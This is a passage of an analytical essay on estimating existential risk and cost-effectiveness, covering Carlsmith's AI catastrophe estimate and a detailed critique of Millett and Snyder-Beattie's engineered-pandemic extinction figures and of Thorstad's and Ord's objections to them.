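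The threshold depends on L, and for an existential catastrophe L can be almost any size. Suppose a government values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The deaths of all eight billion people alive today would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk would be worth its cost if the risk were above 1 in 800,000. Even the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, 0.38%, is about 3,000 times that threshold, though Thorstad's 0.00002% is below it.

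If the government also counts 100 trillion people who might live in the future, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10 billion. Even Thorstad's estimate is about 2,000 times that, which is too high to reject the programme. No one can judge whether a risk is 1 in a billion or 1 in 100 billion, yet the decision would depend on the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. They add that the problem remains even if we ignore future people, because a 1% risk to billions of lives would still seem to justify drastic action, such as stopping AI development. But a 1% risk is not tiny, and people routinely insure against less likely disasters. Acting on a well-founded 1% estimate would therefore not resemble Pascal's wager, and their real objection is that nobody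 has a good basis for the estimate.

However, a small r can make the chance of preventing a catastrophe tiny even when the estimated risk is not. A donor might accept Carlsmith's 5% and believe that her gift removes a billionth of the risk. The chance that her gift prevents a catastrophe is then 1 in 20 billion, and the case for giving again depends on an enormous L.

One way to keep such numbers from determining the decision is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as 1 in a million, but the result then depends on how finely someone divides the risk. If a 1% danger consists of 20,000 separate scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, the cut-off excludes all of them. Another way is to put a ceiling on L, for instance by counting only people who are alive now. This is easier to apply consistently, but it is an ethical decision about how much the future matters, and the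 government should present it as one.

When L is enormous, any chance that the measure will backfire also matters more, because the cost becomes negligible by comparison and the decision depends on whether r is above or below zero. Suppose a policy has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 1% and a 49% chance of raising it by 1%. On average it lowers the risk by 0.02%, so with a large enough L it is worth almost any cost. If the two probabilities should have been the other way round, the policy raises the risk by 0.02% on average, and adopting it is a terrible mistake. People who agree that the stakes are astronomical can therefore still disagree about what to do, and a better estimate of p would not settle the disagreement.

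### How to report an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain how they reached their figures and what evidence they considered, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. A short form can record most of this information. The right-hand column gives the answers for Carlsmith's original estimate.

| What to report | Carlsmith's estimate of April 2021 |
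|---|---|
| The event, the deadline and the precautions assumed | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, allowing for the precautions he expects people to take |
| Value | 5% |
| Range, and how the estimator got it | About 1% to 40%, from setting all the inputs low or high |
| Basis of premise 1 (systems become possible) | His own forecast, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion |
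| Basis of premise 2 (strong incentives) | Argument about how useful planning and strategic awareness are |
| Basis of premise 3 (safe versions much harder) | Argument from how developers train AI systems |
| Basis of premises 4 and 5 (damage, then loss of control) | Judgement about how companies and governments respond to danger, with a few historical comparisons |
| Basis of premise 6 (the loss is a catastrophe) | Mostly an ethical judgement, which he had not examined at length |
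| What would change it | If premises 1 and 2 came true and he learned nothing else, it would rise to 9.9%. For premise 3, he would need to name possible findings and say how far each would move him |

The last row is the most useful for judging resilience, and estimators leave it out most often. They should fill it in before the evidence arrives. An estimator who can't think of any finding that would change her estimate should say so, because a policymaker would then know not to wait for one.

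## A complete assessment of one estimate: extinction from engineered pandemics

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the chance that bioweapons or engineered viruses will wipe out humanity and how much it would be worth paying to reduce that risk. Their paper suits a full assessment because they used three different methods, showed most of their arithmetic and included the cost of a particular measure. They describe the results as rough guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

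### Three ways of estimating the risk

The highest estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.

The accident model is a multiplicative estimate. It starts from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that American research on enhanced viruses would accidentally start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, multiply by four to include other countries, and assume that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end in extinction:

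- Lowest: 0.002% × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year
- Highest: 0.1% × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year

The remaining method extrapolates from past attacks and wars using power laws. Earlier research found that each tenfold rise in deaths makes a chemical or biological attack about a third as likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, and a 10% chance of extinction after any attack that kills more than 5 billion people. For wars, they assume a new one every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in the most extreme wars, and again a 10% chance of extinction:

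- Terrorism: 1 × (5 billion)^(−0.5) × 0.1 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year
- War: 0.5 × (5 billion)^(−0.41) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

| Method | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Accident model, highest | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 12,500 |
| Accident model, lowest | 1 in 62.5 million | 1 in 625,000 |

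The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, and differences in definition don't explain the gap. The survey's 2% is for extinction alone, while the 1 in 10,000 in the accident model also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, which should make the accident model's figures higher.

### What the accident model rests on

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident | 0.002% to 0.1% | Data, such as laboratory incident rates, combined with modelling |
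| Allowance for deliberate misuse | × 2 | Gryphon's judgement that misuse is about as serious a risk as accidents |
| Allowance for other countries | × 4 | An assumption that a quarter of the research is American and that laboratories elsewhere are equally safe |
| Chance that a pandemic ends in extinction | 1 in 10,000 | Judgement |

Even the factor with the most data is uncertain. The top of its range is 50 times the bottom, and the estimates for laboratory influenza that Beard and colleagues compared differed by much more.

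Experience could at least narrow this range. After allowing for misuse and other countries, the chance of a pandemic from this research within fifty years is 33% at the highest rate and 0.8% at the lowest. One such pandemic would therefore favour the highest rate over the lowest by about 41 to 1. Fifty years without one would be much weaker evidence, favouring the lowest rate by only 1.5 to 1. Investigators would also have to agree on where a pandemic began, and they still disagree about Covid-19.

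No comparable evidence exists for the 1 in 10,000 estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it "somewhat arbitrary" but also excessively conservative, so they expect the true figure to be higher. They have some indirect evidence. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, the 1918 influenza reached almost every community on Earth, and researchers accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every infected mouse. An engineered virus might combine such traits, though no known disease does. To cause extinction, though, a virus would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outlast every countermeasure.

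The paper's historical cases show how far even a terrible epidemic can fall short of extinction. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after Europeans brought new diseases. The same loss among 7 billion people would leave 140 million survivors. The paper names only one mammal species that disease has driven extinct, a rat on Christmas Island.

### Conditions and missing routes

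The chance that a pandemic causes extinction should depend on how the pandemic started. An escaped influenza virus is less likely to kill everyone than a weapon designed to do so, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the same 1 in 10,000 to accidents and misuse. If the chance were 1 in a million after an accident and 1 in 1,000 after an attack, the average of the two would be about 1 in 2,000, five times their figure. They say their guess allows for scientists who intend harm, but a reader can't tell how much.

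Doubling the accident rate to cover misuse has a similar problem. Gryphon judged the two risks about equally serious, which doesn't mean that accidents and attacks are equally frequent. If the average attack killed ten times as many people as the average accident, attacks could be a tenth as common and still pose an equal risk.

The accident model leaves out military programmes, terrorists who don't work in laboratories, and any technology that makes dangerous viruses easier to produce. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider new technology the main source of future risk, but they exclude it from both the accident model and the power laws because they think any figure for it would be too contentious. This is a good reason to call those estimates conservative, but readers can't fill the gaps by adding the estimates together, because the same event could count as misuse of research in one and terrorism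 in another.

### Errors in the power laws

The power-law calculation has some faults we can find without waiting for an outcome. For example, it assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but in the paper's own records, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents in 42 years killed anybody. Counting only fatal attacks would reduce the terrorism figure from 1.4 in a million per year to about 3 in 100 million.

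The war figure may be wrong in the opposite direction. Standard lists of wars include only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data came from such a list, the power law should start at 1,000 deaths instead of one, which would raise the result 17-fold to about 9 in a million per year. Their figures for terrorism and war differ by a factor of three, but with both changes they would differ by a factor of about 270.

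The terrorism formula also gives absurd results at the extreme. Under the formula, 85% of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would kill more than 7 billion, the paper's figure for the world population at the time. Millett and Snyder-Beattie evidently don't believe this, since they give attacks that kill more than 5 billion only a 10% chance of causing extinction. If the formula can't be trusted at 7 billion deaths, there is little reason to trust it at 5 billion.

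A curve that falls more steeply at the end might avoid this problem. In a comment under *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a reader who had analysed data on past pandemics reports that such a curve fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme death tolls. The estimate also depends heavily on which past attacks it is extrapolated from. Extrapolating from attacks of every kind, titotal got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over fifty years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism figure implies about 7 in 100,000 over the same period, more than 20,000 times as much.

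### Changing the judged factor

In the accident model, any change in the chance that a pandemic ends in extinction changes the result by the same proportion:

| Chance that a pandemic ends in extinction | Risk per century at the lowest pandemic rate | Risk per century at the highest pandemic rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the paper's figure) | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
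| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 6.25 million | 1 in 125,000 |

The highest estimate in the table is 5,000 times the lowest, because the pandemic rate varies by a factor of 50 and the judged factor by a factor of 100. The range for the judged factor comes from raising and lowering it tenfold, and nothing in the paper shows that this range is wide enough.

The model also shows what someone with a different headline estimate would have to believe. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. At the highest rate, the research would cause about 0.8 pandemics per century, so his figure would require 1 in 24 of them to end in catastrophe. At the lowest rate, the risk would be only 1.6% even if every pandemic ended in extinction. Anyone who accepts Gryphon's range and agrees with Ord must therefore either think these pandemics are extraordinarily dangerous or expect most of the risk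 to come from other sources.

### If the argument is unsound

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They add that this uncertainty is not reassuring when an estimate is very low.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the accident model is unsound, and that the risk in that case is the survey's 2% per century. The model-error correction then gives a total of about 0.21% using the model's highest figure and 0.20% using its lowest. The totals are almost the same, even though the model's figures differ fiftyfold, because nearly all of each total comes from the survey's estimate.

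But if the risk given an unsound model is only 0.01%, the highest figure rises only from 0.0080% to 0.0082%. So the correction is a good reason not to treat 1 in 625,000 as the overall risk, but it doesn't supply a replacement. To choose one, a reader would need to know how far to trust a survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call subjective and unreliable.

### Would agreement between the methods mean much?

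The survey's estimate is far higher than the others, but the ranges from the accident model and the power laws overlap slightly, at between 5 and 8 in 10 million per year. This overlap looks like support for both estimates, since one method starts from laboratory accidents and the other from attacks and wars.

The overlap depends on factors that the same two people chose. If they had used 1 in 100,000 in the accident model, its highest figure would have been well below both power-law figures, while 1 in 1,000 would have given a range that included both. They may not have adjusted anything to make the results agree, but a reader cannot check this. Both methods also leave out new technology, so their estimates could agree closely and still be much too low.

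### Thorstad's objections to the valuation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. They calculate the cost of saving a year of life as:

C / (N × L × R)

C is the measure's $250 billion cost, N is the expected number of extinctions in a century without the measure, L is the number of life-years that extinction would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. The calculation uses an L of about 10¹⁶, which is a population of ten billion for roughly a million years, and an assumed R of 1%. The accident model then gives a cost of between $31 and $1,600 per life-year, and the survey's 2% gives 12.5 cents.

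In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad objects that this ignores every other danger. A person saved from an engineered pandemic may still lose their descendants to nuclear war or AI. If humanity faces a constant total risk r per century, it can expect to last about 1/r centuries, or five centuries if r is 20%. With b for the biological part of the risk, and 10¹² life-years in a century, removing 1% of this century's biological risk saves:

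10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years

The accident model's cost rises to between about $60,000 and $3.1 million per life-year if r is 20%, and is between about $3,000 and $150,000 if r is 1%. Thorstad compares these figures with roughly $100 per life-year for the best global health charities.

Thorstad also says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrongly assume a reduction in biological risk in every future century. He seems to misread them, because their $250 billion buys one century of protection, which they multiply by one century's risk. His formula gives exactly their results if r, the risk per century, is 1 in 10,000. They actually disagree about whether humanity, if it survives this century, will then face a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century or something much higher.

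In his tables, Thorstad miscopied the survey's 0.05% for natural pandemics as 0.5%. The paper uses the 0.05% figure as the low end of its survey range, so his costs for that end are ten times too low, which favours the paper he is criticising.

His remaining objection is that many demographers expect the population to shrink after this century. One projection he cites allows for only about 30 billion more births. If each of those people lives 80 years, L falls to 2.4 × 10¹², and even the accident model's highest risk gives a cost of about $130,000 per life-year. The journal *Ethics* published a version of his argument as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

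Ord replied in the discussion under *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that these are disagreements about assumptions, not mistakes. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, but more contentious to assume that the risk will stay high. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. Even a 1 in 400 chance of humanity lasting that long would make its expected future longer than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Similarly, he argues that adding a few scenarios in which the population collapses would hardly change its average size.

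This reply is arithmetically correct, but it makes the calculation depend on another small probability that nobody can test. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog, quotes a general version of the argument, that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Applied here, a 1% chance of the million-year future is worth 100 centuries, the same as in Thorstad's case of a permanent 1% risk, where the accident model's costs run from $3,000 to $150,000. Ord himself suggests that a better criticism might accept such averages as roughly right but question whether they should guide decisions when they depend so heavily on unlikely, very long futures.

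The economists Alexandrie and Eden raise a different problem with the comparison. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, they argue that preventing extinction could be as valuable as its advocates claim and still not be the best use of the money, because smaller disasters that permanently reduce the population would also prevent a great many future lives.

### His objection to the probability

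None of these arguments changes N. Someone could accept all of them and still think that engineered pandemics have a 2% chance of causing extinction this century.

Thorstad challenges the probability separately in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, also from 2023, where he says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie provide little credible support even for their low estimates. He points out that the Gryphon report doesn't model existential risk and that its worst case is 80 million deaths. He also disputes the claim in their paper that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause human extinction.

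He is right to object that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000 lacks support, because their estimate relies on it alone to get from 80 million deaths to extinction. But the lack of support doesn't show that the figure is too high. His post is mainly about Ord, and he challenges Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics this century by doubting that anyone believes 10,000 reruns of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One commenter replies that we should instead imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier. That is also the right way to think about Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure, though we would still have to guess how many would be deadly enough to cause extinction.

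Thorstad also cites experts who think that terrorists would struggle to make and spread an effective biological weapon. The same commenter objects that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 is a poor guide to what amateurs could do in 2085. That is a fair reason to rely less on this evidence for later decades, but it isn't evidence that the risk will be high.

### Is the measure worth its price?

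Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat anything below $100,000 per life-year as reasonable value by rich-country standards. The table shows how high the extinction risk must be for their measure to meet that standard. The last row uses their own calculation for policymakers who give less weight to the future, which discounts benefits and costs by 5% a year.

| Assumption about the future | Risk needed per century | Estimates that pass |
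|---|---|---|
| A million years at ten billion people | 1 in 40 million | All |
| Constant total risk of 1% per century | 1 in 400,000 | All except the accident model's lowest |
| Constant total risk of 20% per century | 1 in 20,000 | Survey, terrorism and accident model's highest; war is at the threshold |
| 5% yearly discount | 1 in 3,800 | Survey only |

The paper states a different threshold for the discounted case, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, which conflicts with its own cost figures. At a 5% discount rate, the survey's 2% per century gives $1,300 per life-year, so a cost of $100,000 per life-year corresponds to a risk of about 0.026% per century, or 1 in 380,000 per year. The threshold should therefore be nearly 40 times lower than stated. The accident model's highest figure still falls short of this corrected threshold, but only by a factor of about three.

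In the discounted case, the decision therefore depends on the judged factor. At the highest pandemic rate, the measure passes if at least 1 in 3,000 pandemics would end in extinction, and fails at the paper's estimate of 1 in 10,000. R, the share of the risk that the measure would remove, is no better supported. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose 1% because they expected that a weapon designed to cause extinction would defeat most medical defences. If the measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher.

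However, the measure may be worth its price even without the extinction estimate. The World Bank expected the same improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Soares put the cost of Covid-19 at ten trillion dollars. If the world would otherwise suffer one pandemic that costly each century, preventing a fifth of that loss would save two trillion dollars, eight times the measure's price. Millett and Snyder-Beattie leave this benefit out of their results, which compare the extinction risk only with smaller biological attacks.

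They also mention much cheaper measures. When they wrote, the treaty against biological weapons had a support staff of three and a budget below $1 million a year, while the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban had about $77 million. Spending $77 million a year on the biological treaty would cost $7.7 billion over a century. This would be as cost-effective as the health measure if it removed about 0.03% of the extinction risk, but nobody has measured whether it would.

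A decision-maker can reasonably conclude from the paper that the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic justifies cheap precautions and further research, and that better health systems may be worth funding for the sake of ordinary pandemics alone. None of its probabilities is reliable enough to quote as the risk of extinction or to rank engineered pandemics against AI. Nor can the paper be used to decide whether to fund a costly measure that would be worthwhile if 1 in 3,000 pandemics ended in extinction but not if 1 in 10,000 did.
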